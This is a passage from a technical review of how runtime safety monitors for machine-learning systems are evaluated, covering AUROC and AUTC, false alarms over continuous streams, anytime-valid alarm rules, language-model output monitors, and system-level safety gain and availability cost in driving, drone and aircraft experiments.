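The AUTC thus depends only on the distance between the average scores of normal and OOD inputs, not on how much the scores overlap. A monitor that scores every normal input 0.4 and every OOD input 0.6 makes no errors at any threshold between these values, but its AUTC is 0.4. A second monitor scores 80% of normal inputs 0 and the rest 1, and 80% of OOD inputs 1 and the rest 0. Its FPR and FNR are both 20% at every threshold between 0 and 1, yet it has a better (lower) AUTC of 0.2.

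Among the simulated detectors, one with a perfect AUROC has an AUTC of 42.7%, while detector 8, which misses 80% of OOD inputs at a 5% FPR, has a lower, and therefore better, AUTC of 31.9%.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge several limits of AUTC. It gives both errors equal weight, and it favours extreme scores even where a designer wants the score to be an accurate probability. It also changes if someone rescales the scores. Stretching scores of 0.4 and 0.6 to 0 and 1 improves the first monitor's AUTC from 0.4 to 0 without changing which alarms it could raise. They recommend reporting the two areas separately, along with both error rates at a fixed threshold.

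The paper's experiment with ODIN and SNGP does not settle whether wide separation makes a monitor more reliable on new data. For each monitor, AUTC ranked the three OOD sets by difficulty in the same order as AUROC, so it added little in this experiment. The plot itself is probably more useful than AUTC, which summarizes it in one number.

### When AUROC is useful

AUROC is a reasonable metric for researchers comparing scores before anyone has chosen an application. They do not yet have an agreed FPR limit, cost ratio or base rate, and a comparison at one arbitrary threshold could favour a score that happens to do well there.

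AUROC also avoids several of the problems described above. Rescaling a score does not change its AUROC, so researchers can compare a monitor that outputs a probability with one that outputs a distance. The expected value does not depend on the proportions of normal and OOD inputs in the test set. AUROC is also the same whichever class a paper calls positive, as long as the score is reversed to match, so the confusion over FPR95 does not arise.

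If one monitor's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, AUROC ranks them correctly for every application. If the curves cross, AUROC may rank them incorrectly at the FPRs that matter. Researchers can then report the area over a limited range, such as FPRs up to 5%, or the detection rates at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. AUROC is useful for shortlisting scores, but deciding whether to deploy a monitor requires knowing both error rates at the threshold it will use.

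### What a report should state

The table lists the facts a reader needs to judge a monitor. The examples use the test set of 10,000 normal and 200 OOD images, assuming that half of the OOD images show fog and half show unknown objects.

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | OOD inputs, whether or not the model's prediction is right |
| Positive class | OOD, so a false positive is an alarm on a normal image |
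| Threshold and how it was chosen | 1.645, the 95th percentile of the scores of 999 separate normal images, fixed before the test |
| FPR, with its interval | 500 of 10,000, or 5% (4.6% to 5.4%) |
| FNR for each OOD set, with its interval | Fog: 12 of 100, or 12% (7% to 20%). Unknown objects: 28 of 100, or 28% (20% to 37%) |
| Assumed base rate, and the precision it implies | 0.1% OOD inputs, in equal parts fog and unknown objects, so about 1.6% of alarms would be correct |

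## Error rates when the monitor runs continuously

The error rates so far are for single inputs. A deployed monitor checks a stream of inputs, often several per second, so even a low false positive rate can produce frequent alarms. Successive inputs are also similar, which affects how often the monitor interrupts the system and whether it catches a problem in time.

### False alarms per hour

A monitor that checks ten images a second checks 36,000 an hour. With an FPR of 0.1%, it flags 36 normal images an hour on average, or one every 100 seconds, and with an FPR of 5% it flags 1,800 an hour. It would need an FPR of about 0.0001% to average one false alarm a day.

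If errors on different inputs are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* normal inputs is

1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ

For an FPR of 0.1% and 1,000 inputs, this is 63%. At ten images a second, 1,000 inputs take less than two minutes.

People can handle only a limited number of alarms. *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Adnan, 2013) describes the 1994 explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery, where two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the ten minutes before the explosion. Many of the plant's alarms were genuine, but the operators failed to recognise the stuck valve that led to the explosion.

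### Errors that come in bursts

Successive video frames are similar, so a frame that triggers a false alarm is usually followed by others that do the same. This clusters the flagged frames in time without changing their average number. If the 36 false flags an hour come in three bursts of 12, the chance of any false alarm in a given 100 seconds is about 8% instead of 63%.

The number of false alarms then depends on whether each flagged frame or each cluster of them counts as one. *The False Alarms induced by Gaussian Noise in Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2022) counts each cluster of threshold crossings as a single false alarm. By that rule, the monitor has three false alarms an hour, although it still flags 36 frames.

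A designer who ignores correlation between checks can set the threshold too high. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) examines detectors that repeatedly compare a sliding window of recent data with reference data. If the checks were independent, a false-alarm probability of 1 in 1,000 per check would give one false alarm per 1,000 checks on average. Overlapping windows make the actual interval between false alarms longer, and according to the paper, such detectors often miss too many changes without anyone noticing. It is better to measure the alarm rate directly. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) simulates long periods of normal operation, counts the false alarms at several thresholds, and interpolates to find the threshold with the desired rate. For a camera monitor, recorded normal drives could serve the same purpose.

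Correlation also affects missed detections. Suppose a monitor has a per-frame FNR of 20% and an unknown object stays in view for ten frames. If errors were independent, the monitor would miss the object in all ten frames about once in ten million encounters. But if the monitor always detects 80% of such objects and never detects the rest, it misses the object in 20% of encounters, however long the object stays in view.

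### Errors and delay over a whole run

For many systems, the useful unit is a run, such as one drive, flight or robot task. The two error rates then become:

- run-level FPR: the share of safe runs in which the monitor raises an alarm at any time;
- run-level FNR: the share of unsafe runs in which it raises no alarm in time.

A run is "safe" here if nothing in it should have triggered an alarm. Under the OOD target, for example, a run is unsafe if it contains an OOD input. The run-level FPR usually rises with the length of the run, so a rate measured on two-minute drives doesn't apply to two-hour drives.

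Detection delay is the time from the start of the problem to the alarm. If a car needs two seconds to stop, an alarm one second before a collision comes too late and counts as a miss. *Targeted Event Detection* (2010) therefore counts an alarm as a detection only if it comes within a fixed window after the event begins.

Evaluations also need a rule for alarms raised before a fault begins. A monitor that can't recognise a fault at all, but has an independent FPR of 0.1% per input, raises at least one alarm in 63% of runs of 1,000 inputs. If any alarm in a faulty run counted as a detection, the monitor's run-level FNR would appear to be only 37%. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), a paper on monitoring sensor networks, counts an alarm before the fault begins as false.

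Even with these rules, some detections happen by chance. A monitor that flags 5% of inputs at random has a 64% chance of raising at least one alarm in a window of 20 inputs. Reporting its 5% FPR per input alongside its 36% FNR per event would make the monitor look useful. The earlier check, that the FPR and FNR of a monitor without skill add up to 1, works only if both rates are measured over the same unit.

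Average detection delay can also mislead, because studies treat missed faults differently. Suppose each run continues for 334 steps after a fault begins, and a monitor detects half of the faults after 10 steps and misses the rest. Its average delay is 10 steps if the study excludes missed faults, but 172 if it counts each one as 334. The share of faults detected before the deadline is more informative than either average.

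A designer can control the run-level FPR without modelling the correlation by using the highest OOD score in each run as the run's score, then applying the single-input conformal calibration to these run scores. Limiting the average run-level FPR to 5% takes at least 19 normal runs. If each run had 1,000 independent inputs, calibrating on single inputs for the same limit would take about 19,500 normal inputs, roughly as many as 19 runs contain. Calibrating on runs allows any dependence between inputs within a run, but the runs must be exchangeable, including in their lengths.

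### Requiring several flags

One way to reduce false alarms is to trigger the fallback only after several flags in a row. In this discussion, a flag is a single score above the threshold, and an alarm is what triggers the fallback. If each input is flagged independently with probability *p*, the average number of inputs until *n* flags in a row is

(1 − *p*ⁿ) / ((1 − *p*)*p*ⁿ)

Suppose a monitor has an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 20%, and raises an alarm only after three flags in a row. The probability that three consecutive normal inputs are all flagged is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. On average, the monitor checks 8,420 normal inputs before it raises a false alarm, which takes 14 minutes at ten inputs a second. When the inputs are OOD, the monitor flags each one with probability 80% and raises an alarm after an average of 4.8 inputs, or about half a second.

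*Randomizing a Sliding M-of-N Detector to Control False Alarm Rate* (Abraham, 2025) analyses a more flexible rule, which raises an alarm when the monitor has flagged at least *M* of the last *N* inputs. The table compares three rules for the same monitor, assuming that errors are independent and that each rule starts over after an alarm.

| Rule | False alarms per hour | Average inputs until a correct alarm | Missed if the OOD object appears in only five inputs |
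|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 1,800 | 1.25 | 0.03% |
| Three of the last five | 22 | 3.8 | 6% |
| Three in a row | 4.3 | 4.8 | 28% |

Requiring three flags in a row cuts false alarms by a factor of more than 400, but the monitor then misses more than a quarter of the objects that appear only briefly. Raising the threshold for single inputs instead would be worse, missing about 54% of these objects at 4.3 false alarms an hour if the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

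The improvement is much smaller when errors are correlated. Suppose the input after a false flag is also falsely flagged 90% of the time, with the overall FPR still 5%. The false flags then come in about 180 bursts an hour, and 81% of the bursts last at least three inputs. Requiring three flags in a row reduces false alarms only from 180 to 146 an hour.

Correlation between errors also affects misses. If the overall FNR is 20% but each miss is followed by another 90% of the time, the three-in-a-row rule misses 12% of OOD objects that stay in view for ten inputs, compared with 4% if errors were independent.

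Results from real sensor data suggest that using more frames may improve a monitor only slightly. *TRIM* (2026) monitors a 3D object detection network using a trained model that takes the network's internal activity over several frames as input. At a threshold that detected 95% of the cases it should flag, using eight frames instead of one reduced the false alarm rate from 82.6% to 77.4%.

A designer can compensate for correlation by making the rule stricter, but detection then takes longer. *Changepoint detection for dependent Gaussian sequences* (2013) found that with positively correlated data, settings that controlled false alarms made detection significantly slower.

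### Accumulating evidence with a limit on false alarms

Anytime-valid monitoring limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole run, even if nobody knows in advance how long the run will last. The monitor accumulates evidence against the hypothesis that all is normal:

1. Start with evidence *M*₀ = 1.
2. For each input, calculate a factor *E*<sub>*t*</sub> that is never negative. If all is normal, its expected value, given everything observed so far, must be at most 1.
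3. Multiply the evidence by this factor: *M*<sub>*t*</sub> = *M*<sub>*t*−1</sub> × *E*<sub>*t*</sub>.
4. Raise an alarm when the evidence reaches 1/*α*, which is 20 for a limit of 5%.

Ville's inequality then gives

P(*M*<sub>*t*</sub> ≥ 1/*α* at any time, if all is normal) ≤ *α*

The evidence works like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that something is wrong. If nothing is wrong, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's expected money never exceeds $1, even if they stop on reaching $20. A gambler who reaches $20 with probability *P* has expected money of at least 20*P*, so *P* can't exceed 1/20.

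*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) contrasts Ville's inequality, which limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole run, with Markov's inequality, which gives the same limit for one moment chosen in advance. An ordinary test that checks a p-value after every input doesn't limit the probability over the whole run, because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

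A simple factor is 1 / (2√*p*), where *p* is the input's p-value. If normal inputs have independent p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the factor averages 1. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the evidence by 5, so two such inputs at the start of a run raise it to 25 and trigger an alarm. A p-value above 0.25 reduces the evidence.

A monitor that uses this factor can become slow to detect problems later in the run. After 100 normal inputs, the evidence typically falls to about 4 in a billion, and the monitor then needs 14 inputs with a p-value of 0.01 to raise an alarm. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) addresses this by dividing the initial stake among bets that begin at different times. A bet that begins just before the problem has lost nothing, so with a thousandth of the stake it would need seven such inputs. The limit on false alarms still holds for the total across all bets.

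The limit applies to each run separately, so with *α* at 5%, up to 50 of 1,000 normal runs may contain a false alarm on average. Ville's inequality does not limit missed detections or delay.

### When the assumption behind the limit fails

Ville's inequality doesn't require independent inputs, but each factor must have an expected value of at most 1 given everything observed so far. Suppose unusual but in-distribution images come in bursts. After one such image, the next is likely to have a low p-value too, so its expected factor is above 1 and the evidence can grow even though nothing is wrong.

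Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested this assumption on a monitor used to decide when to adjust the correction of forecasting models. They ran it on five real data streams with a false alarm limit of 5%. All 135 runs produced at least one alarm, although at most about seven would be expected to if the assumption held. On artificial scores that met the assumption, the same monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.

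Some of the alarms on real data may reflect changes in the data, since Han and Qu do not claim that the streams were stable. But they also tested the full system on artificial data with no drift, and all 60 runs produced alarms. The system's own adjustments had made the scores violate the assumption. Han and Qu recommend testing the complete monitor on normal data and publishing the number of alarms alongside any theoretical limit.

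### Monitoring a learned safety certificate

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a safety argument for robots and other control systems. A barrier certificate is a function *B* of the system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state and does not rise on average as the system moves. If *B* starts at 0.05, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 5%. A certificate learned from data may stop being valid when conditions change.

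The monitor multiplies its evidence at each step by

1 + *λ* × (change in *B*)

where *λ* is the size of the bet, which the monitor chooses before it observes the change. If the certificate is valid, the expected change is zero or negative, so the expected factor is at most 1 even when successive states depend on each other. Keeping *λ* at or below 1/*B* prevents the factor from becoming negative. The monitor bets more after a sustained rise in *B* and nothing when its recent net change is negative, so the evidence doesn't shrink while *B* is falling.

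Cao and colleagues tested the false alarm limit on two simulated systems with valid certificates. They ran 1,000 simulations from each of 1,000 starting states, with the limit set at 5%. In one system, the worst starting state led to false alarms in 0.9% of runs, and the other system had no false alarms.

They then disturbed the second system so that its certificate became invalid. With a stricter threshold early in the run, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but the system never reached an unsafe state. Those alarms are correct if the monitor is meant to detect an invalid certificate, but false positives if it is meant to detect unsafe runs. The monitor tests the certificate, not whether inputs are OOD, although a change in conditions can trigger an alarm.

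In a separate test, a simulated robot arm performed three tasks under six faults, such as a rotated movement command or a constant force on the hand. Without a monitor, the arm left its safe workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. Cao and colleagues then stopped the arm at each alarm and compared three thresholds:

| Alarm threshold during the run | Faulty runs with an alarm (of 180) | Runs that still left the workspace | Median warning before leaving |
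|---|---|---|---|
| Starts low and rises to 1/*α* | 137 | 19 | 2.6 seconds |
| Constant at 1/*α* | 131 | 40 | 3.2 seconds |
| Starts high and falls to 1/*α* | 63 | 65 | 2.5 seconds |

If a run counts as unsafe when the arm would have left the workspace, the run-level false negative rate is about 23% for the low initial threshold, 48% for the constant one and 78% for the high one. The monitor raises an alarm in nearly the same number of runs with the low and constant thresholds, but it misses about twice as many unsafe runs with the constant one because many alarms come too late. Under some faults, the arm left the workspace within two seconds, before enough evidence had accumulated.

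The warning times don't show this difference because they include only runs in which an alarm came before the arm left. Starting with a low threshold never delays an alarm, but it lowers the median warning time by adding runs with short warnings.

None of the 30 runs without a fault triggered an alarm at any of the three settings, but with so few runs the true run-level false positive rate could still be as high as about 10%. The nominal limit was also 10%, but it doesn't hold for the threshold that starts low, whose proved limit is about 27%.

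### The same errors in language-model monitoring

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks a language model's output for incorrect or harmful content as the model produces it. The monitor doesn't look for OOD inputs, but its errors are counted the same way. A run is one answer or conversation. At each step, a separate model estimates how likely the output is to be safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold.

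They define the false alarm risk as the probability that the monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe run, and the missed detection risk as the probability that it raises none during an unsafe run. To limit either risk, they set the alarm threshold with the conformal method described earlier, calibrating on safe runs for false alarms and on unsafe runs for missed detections. One version of the monitor keeps the risk within the limit on average over calibration sets. A stricter version keeps it within the limit, with high confidence, for the calibration set actually used.

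In one experiment, two language models attempted mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 90% right and Mistral-7B got 26%. Both versions of the monitor kept false alarms within their limits and typically flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with e-valuator, which accumulates evidence that a run resembles past failures. E-valuator caught at least as many wrong solutions at some false-alarm limits, but much later.

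The anytime-valid version of e-valuator exceeded its false alarm limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral-7B's solutions. A likely reason is that its guarantee requires the true ratio between two probability distributions, which the method has to estimate from data.

The quality of the safety estimate mattered more than the alarm rule. With false alarms limited to about 30%, monitors caught more than 90% of Mistral-7B's wrong solutions when they used a model trained to check mathematical steps, and about 50% when they used Mistral-7B's own token probabilities. Schirmer and colleagues could also keep missed detections within a chosen limit, but strict limits caused many false alarms.

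Their delay figure is the fraction of the run completed before a correct alarm. It is measured from the start of the run, not from the first mistake, and leaves out runs the monitor missed. An alarm before the mistake counts as an early detection, so the figure doesn't measure how quickly the monitor reacts to a mistake.

*CURA* (2026) reports run-level results for AI agents that operate computers. Its monitor detected 24% of failed runs when it raised false alarms in 1.9% of successful runs, 41% at a false positive rate of 5.6%, and 56% at 14.0%. At the highest of these false positive rates, it still missed 44% of failed runs.

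### Choosing a detector by speed or by accuracy

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight OOD detectors on a simulated moon landing. It used nine kinds of anomaly, including noisy sensors, a stuck engine command and altered physics, with 20 runs of each. Every anomaly began at step 166 of a 500-step run. If a detector never raised an alarm after that, the paper recorded its delay as 334 steps.

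The table shows averages over the nine anomalies for four of the detectors. The false alarm rate is per step, at a threshold that catches 95% of the steps after the anomaly begins.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error of a model of the spacecraft's movement (PEDM) | 0.874 | 37.8% | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49.2 |
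| Density of normal states | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74.3% | 108.9 |

PEDM has the best AUROC and false alarm rate of the eight detectors but is the slowest to raise an alarm. The time-series detector, which summarises the last several steps, is almost as accurate and the fastest. The same detector has the best AUROC and the lowest false alarm rate for eight of the nine anomalies, but another detector often has the shortest delay.

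For one anomaly, which changes the physics only when the main engine fires, a different detector is best on each of the three measures. PEDM has the highest AUROC, 0.636. The time-series detector has the lowest false alarm rate, 76.4%. CUSUM, which adds up deviations from normal, has the shortest average delay, 146 steps. But CUSUM's AUROC is 0.470, slightly worse than guessing, so its alarms are probably not a response to the anomaly.

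Comparing delays is not a fair way to compare the scores, because the detectors set their thresholds by different rules. Most use a high percentile of the normal scores, while PEDM uses the highest score from a held-out set of normal data. A lower threshold would shorten PEDM's delay but cause more false alarms. A detector that flagged 5% of steps at random would have an average delay of about 20 steps, shorter than any detector in the benchmark.

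Accuracy figures can also be distorted when a detector's scores change over the course of a normal run. Mittag and colleagues tested a detector based on how quickly nearby trajectories diverge. Its AUROC was 0.901 when they compared steps before and after the anomaly, but its scores also tend to rise during normal landings. When they compared each step with the same step of a normal run, its AUROC fell to 0.539.

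To compare detection speed fairly, a tester would set each detector's threshold to give the same run-level FPR on normal runs of the same length, then report the share of anomalies each detects before the deadline.

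## Whether the alarms make the whole system safer

A monitor can detect most failures in time and still leave the system no safer. An alarm helps only if it leads the system to do something safer than it otherwise would have. Testers therefore have to compare the whole system, including the fallback and any people who must respond, with and without the monitor.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

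Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for this comparison. They start from two scores for what happens after a prediction. The safety return *S* adds up how safe the system and its surroundings are at each later step of the run, and the mission return *M* adds up the progress the system makes with its task. The three measures are averages over the inputs the system can expect to meet:

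safety gain (SG) = average of (*S*<sub>monitored</sub> − *S*<sub>unmonitored</sub>)

residual hazard (RH) = average of (*S*<sub>perfect</sub> − *S*<sub>monitored</sub>)

availability cost (AC) = average of (*M*<sub>unmonitored</sub> − *M*<sub>monitored</sub>)

Here "perfect" refers to a system whose model is always right. Safety gain (SG) is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard (RH) is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the progress lost because of the monitor. SG and RH always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. SG can be negative if the monitor makes the system less safe.

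Calculating the returns exactly would require predicting everything that happens after each input, so testers approximate them with labelled test data and a rule for what follows each combination of prediction and alarm. That rule contains the assumptions about safety, and Guerin and colleagues point out that researchers rarely state them.

### How the measures relate to the error rates

The simplest rule treats every input separately. Accepting a wrong prediction scores 0 for safety, and anything else scores 1. Rejecting a right prediction scores 0 for the mission, and anything else scores 1. If *e* is the share of predictions that are wrong, then

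SG = *e* × (1 − FNR)

RH = *e* × FNR

AC = (1 − *e*) × FPR

Each measure is an error rate or detection rate multiplied by the share of inputs it applies to. For the OOD target, *e* is the share of inputs that are OOD. In the earlier test set of 10,200 inputs, the model was wrong on 420, and the perfect OOD monitor flagged 120 of these errors and 80 correct predictions. For model errors, its SG is 120 / 10,200 = 1.2%, its RH is 2.9% and its AC is 0.8%.

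Because SG can't exceed *e* under this rule, a gain of 0.1 is perfect if the model is wrong on 10% of inputs and poor if it is wrong on 80%. Readers should convert the measures back into rates before judging a monitor. One of Guerin and colleagues' experiments shows why. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and tested two monitors on a mixture of ordinary test images and copies with altered brightness. One monitor used the network's own features, and the other features from a separate autoencoder.

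| Source of the features | SG | RH | AC | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 | 43% | 45% |
| The network itself | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 77% | 23% |

The second monitor's false positive and false negative rates add up to 100%, so it did no better than rejecting 23% of the images at random. It still shows a small safety gain with a modest downside. Any random monitor has a positive safety gain under this rule, because some of the predictions it discards are bound to be wrong.

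The simple rule stops working when its assumptions don't hold:

- Errors differ in severity. In an example from Guerin and colleagues, a car that reads a "speed limit 30" sign as "speed limit 20" is in much less danger than one that reads a stop sign as "speed limit 30". A monitor could catch 90% of errors and miss all the dangerous ones.
- A false alarm can cause harm as well as delay.
- A correct alarm may fail to prevent the harm. It may also interrupt the mission, which the simple rule treats as free.
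- An alarm changes what happens next. A car that has stopped doesn't meet the inputs it would have met by driving on.

### A simulated emergency stop

Guerin and colleagues used a driving simulator to show how much these assumptions matter. A car drives along a city street until a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes when a pedestrian found by its object detector overlaps a danger zone ahead.

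The monitor stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if the detector's boxes change implausibly from frame to frame, such as when a box suddenly appears in front of the car. The test consisted of 53 runs of the scene, each 220 frames long, with twelve kinds of image fault, including smoke, rain, sun flare and missing blocks of pixels.

They then scored the same monitor in two ways. First, they applied the simple rule to each frame, counting a frame as wrong if the detector missed an object or reported one that wasn't there. Second, they counted collisions with the pedestrian and frames in which the car was moving.

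| Scoring | SG | RH | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors, frame by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks good when judged frame by frame, with an FNR of 24% and an FPR of 9%, but much worse when judged by what happened to the car. Without the monitor, 8 of the 53 runs (15%) ended in a collision. The monitor prevented half of these collisions but cut driving time by 80%, an average of 176 frames per run.

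The losses in availability differ so much because the car stays stopped after an alarm. A false alarm early in the run eliminates nearly all the driving time but counts as only one bad frame in the frame-by-frame score. If each correctly processed frame had an independent 9% chance of triggering a false alarm, the first would come after about 12 frames on average.

Some alarms also count as false under frame-by-frame scoring but as correct when the whole system is scored. For example, a real pedestrian who steps out suddenly could trigger the check for implausible boxes. If the detector has found the pedestrian, the alarm counts as false in the frame-by-frame score, even though stopping is right.

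Leaving the car parked in a random 80% of the runs would lose no more driving time than the monitor did, and it would prevent about 6 of the 8 collisions on average. The monitor did worse, though with so few collisions the difference could be due to chance. The experiment gives no evidence that the monitor chose good moments to stop.

The figures also depend on how the simulation works. The car stops instantly, which makes the monitor look safer than it would be on a road. The car also can't resume driving after a false alarm, which makes the loss of availability look larger. The safety score counts only collisions with the pedestrian, so it would not count another car hitting this one from behind. The runs contained deliberate image faults, so the 80% loss does not describe driving in clear conditions. With 8 collisions, the 95% interval for the share of collisions prevented is 22% to 78%.

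### Rejecting a good landing site

The monitor's false alarms could only waste driving time in the braking test, but they can endanger people in Guerin and colleagues' third experiment, which involves a drone. The drone has lost track of its position over a city and must land. A network labels each pixel of a low-resolution camera image as road, building, tree, low vegetation and so on. The drone then looks for circular areas without roads or buildings and chooses the one with the lowest hazard score.

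The monitor re-examines each candidate site at full resolution and rejects any where it detects a road or building. If no candidate is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

The test used 70 original images and five altered versions of each, for a total of 420. When scored on each candidate site separately, the monitor had an SG of 0.805 and an RH of 0.195. These add up to 1, so they appear to be shares of the unsafe candidates, which would mean the monitor detected about 80% of them and had an FNR of about 20%.

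When safety was judged by the site where the drone finally landed, the safety gain (SG) was 0.108 and the residual hazard (RH) was 0.212, so the monitor removed only about a third of the hazard. Guerin and colleagues attribute the gap to the monitor rejecting good sites, which may have left the drone with no other safe place to land. They found that the safety gain could be negative.

A short calculation shows when that happens. Let *e* be the share of first-choice sites that are unsafe, and let *g* be the chance that the alternative is safe, whether it is another site or the parachute. Assume that *g* is the same whether or not the first choice was safe. Then

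change in the share of safe landings = *e* × (1 − FNR) × *g* − (1 − *e*) × FPR × (1 − *g*)

The part before the minus sign counts unsafe sites that the monitor exchanges for safe ones, and the part after it counts safe sites exchanged for unsafe ones. Suppose 20% of first choices are unsafe and the monitor has an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 10%.

| Chance that the alternative is safe | Change in safe landings |
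|---|---|
| 90% | +13.6 percentage points |
| 50% | +4.0 points |
| 33% | 0 |
| 20% | −3.2 points |

The error rates are the same in every row. If the alternative is safe less than a third of the time, the drone is safer without the monitor. The earlier break-even condition was a tradeoff between harm and availability, but here false alarms can also cause harm, so designers can't justify them simply by putting safety ahead of convenience.

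### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues applied the same three measures to the runway network used as an example throughout. They divide monitors into three kinds and built one of each. The first is the OOD monitor described earlier. The second, an operating-domain monitor, checks that the aircraft is within the limits for a normal approach, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and a roll of at most 10 degrees. The third, a model-scope monitor, compares the network's internal features with the ranges recorded for correct detections in training.

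The network was trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, all within the approach limits. The ordinary test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, and some of these images are outside the limits. Dario and colleagues made 15 altered copies of this test set, one for each combination of five kinds of corruption and three strengths.

They scored the monitors with the simple rule. On the ordinary test set, the network was wrong on 20.2% of images. The last two columns of the table divide RH by 0.202 and AC by 0.798 to give the error rates.

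| Monitor | SG | RH | AC | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 77% | 20% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 80% | 19% |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 80% | 8% |
| Operating domain and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 63% | 34% |
| Operating domain and model scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 63% | 25% |
| OOD and model scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 65% | 25% |
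| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 52% | 39% |

The OOD monitor's false positive and false negative rates added up to 99%, so on ordinary images its alarms carried almost no information about whether the network was wrong. The model-scope monitor caught nearly as many errors with less than half as many false alarms. Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors, whereas rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught 41% of the errors on average.

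The combined safety gains that Dario and colleagues report come close to the sum of the separate ones, but this doesn't establish their conclusion that the monitors complement each other. Three monitors that rejected images at random, independently of one another and at the same rates as these, would have combined gains even closer to the sum.

A better test is to measure what each monitor adds to the others. Adding the OOD monitor to the model-scope monitor raises SG by 0.031 and AC by 0.136, so it loses 4.4 correct predictions for each extra error caught. Rejecting images at random from those the model-scope monitor accepts would lose about 4.5 for each error caught. AC somewhat overstates the loss, because some of the ordinary test images were outside the approach limits or unusual in other ways, and an operator might want to reject those even when the network is right.

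The OOD monitor was much more active on the corrupted images. The table shows its results for four of the 15 corruptions.

| Corruption | Network wrong | SG | RH | AC | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight defocus blur | 24.6% | 0.073 | 0.173 | 0.267 | 70% | 35% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 0.421 | 0.000 | 0.579 | 0% | 100% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 0.199 | 0.062 | 0.587 | 24% | 79% |
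| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 0.060 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 85% | 22% |

Under medium defocus blur, the monitor rejected every image, including the 57.9% on which the network found the runway correctly. This leaves no hazard, but switching off the camera would have produced the same figures. Under medium frosted blur, the monitor's false positive and false negative rates add up to more than 100%, so it rejected a smaller share of the wrong predictions than of the right ones.

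The arithmetic supports Dario and colleagues' view that such rejections are tolerable because corrupted images are rare. If 1% of images had medium defocus blur and the rest were like the ordinary test set, the OOD monitor's overall availability cost would rise only from 0.150 to 0.154. But because the blurred images are rare, catching every error on them would raise the overall safety gain only from 0.041 to 0.045. Nearly all of the lost availability comes from ordinary images, where the monitor's alarms are hardly better than random.

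Availability cost (AC) can also fall without the service improving. The OOD monitor rejects practically every image under both slight and strong noise, but its AC is 0.679 under slight noise and 0.184 under strong noise. AC is lower under strong noise because there are fewer correct predictions for the monitor to reject. An engineer planning the fallback needs the total share of images rejected, which is SG + AC.

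The model-scope monitor failed differently. Under medium noise, it rejected 37% of the correct predictions and only 6% of the wrong ones. This is probably because it checks the features of the boxes that the network draws, so it has nothing to check when noise hides the runway and the network draws no box.

These tests measured how many wrong predictions the monitors discarded, but none of them simulated a landing. Discarding a prediction only helps if the aircraft has another way to find the runway or can safely abandon the approach.

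### Whether the fallback is safe and there is time for it

Sinha and colleagues' drone simulations show that a system can fail even with a perfect monitor if its fallback is poor. One drone's monitor had an FPR and FNR of zero, but the drone came down on the road because it planned its emergency landing too late.

As it approached the road, and before anything had gone wrong, the drone that had planned ahead slowed down until it had found a safe route to the far side.

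In another test, the drone's vision failed while it was guiding a landing. A controller designed on the assumption that the vision would always work crashed the drone. The controller with a planned fallback broke off the landing and flew safely up into open space. Landing had been the safe response over the road, so a designer can't assume that one fallback is always safe.

Keeping a fallback ready can reduce availability even if the monitor never raises an alarm, as when the drone slows down before it reaches the road. A tester can measure this loss only by comparing complete missions with and without the monitored design, because false alarm counts don't include it.

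The fallback also needs time to work. Sinha and colleagues' safety guarantee requires the alarm to come no later than the first unacceptable error, because the controller plans its escape from the last reliable position. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres a second and needs about 12 metres to stop under hard braking. The previous section's rule of waiting for three flags in a row takes about half a second on average, which adds nearly 7 metres. If a pedestrian is 15 metres away when the detector begins to fail, the car is still moving at about 28 km/h when it reaches them, even though the monitor's records would show a correct alarm.

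### Whether people still respond

Many systems rely on a person to act on the alarm. In a paper presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) warns that operators may trust a system's outputs too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the role expected of the person is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions.

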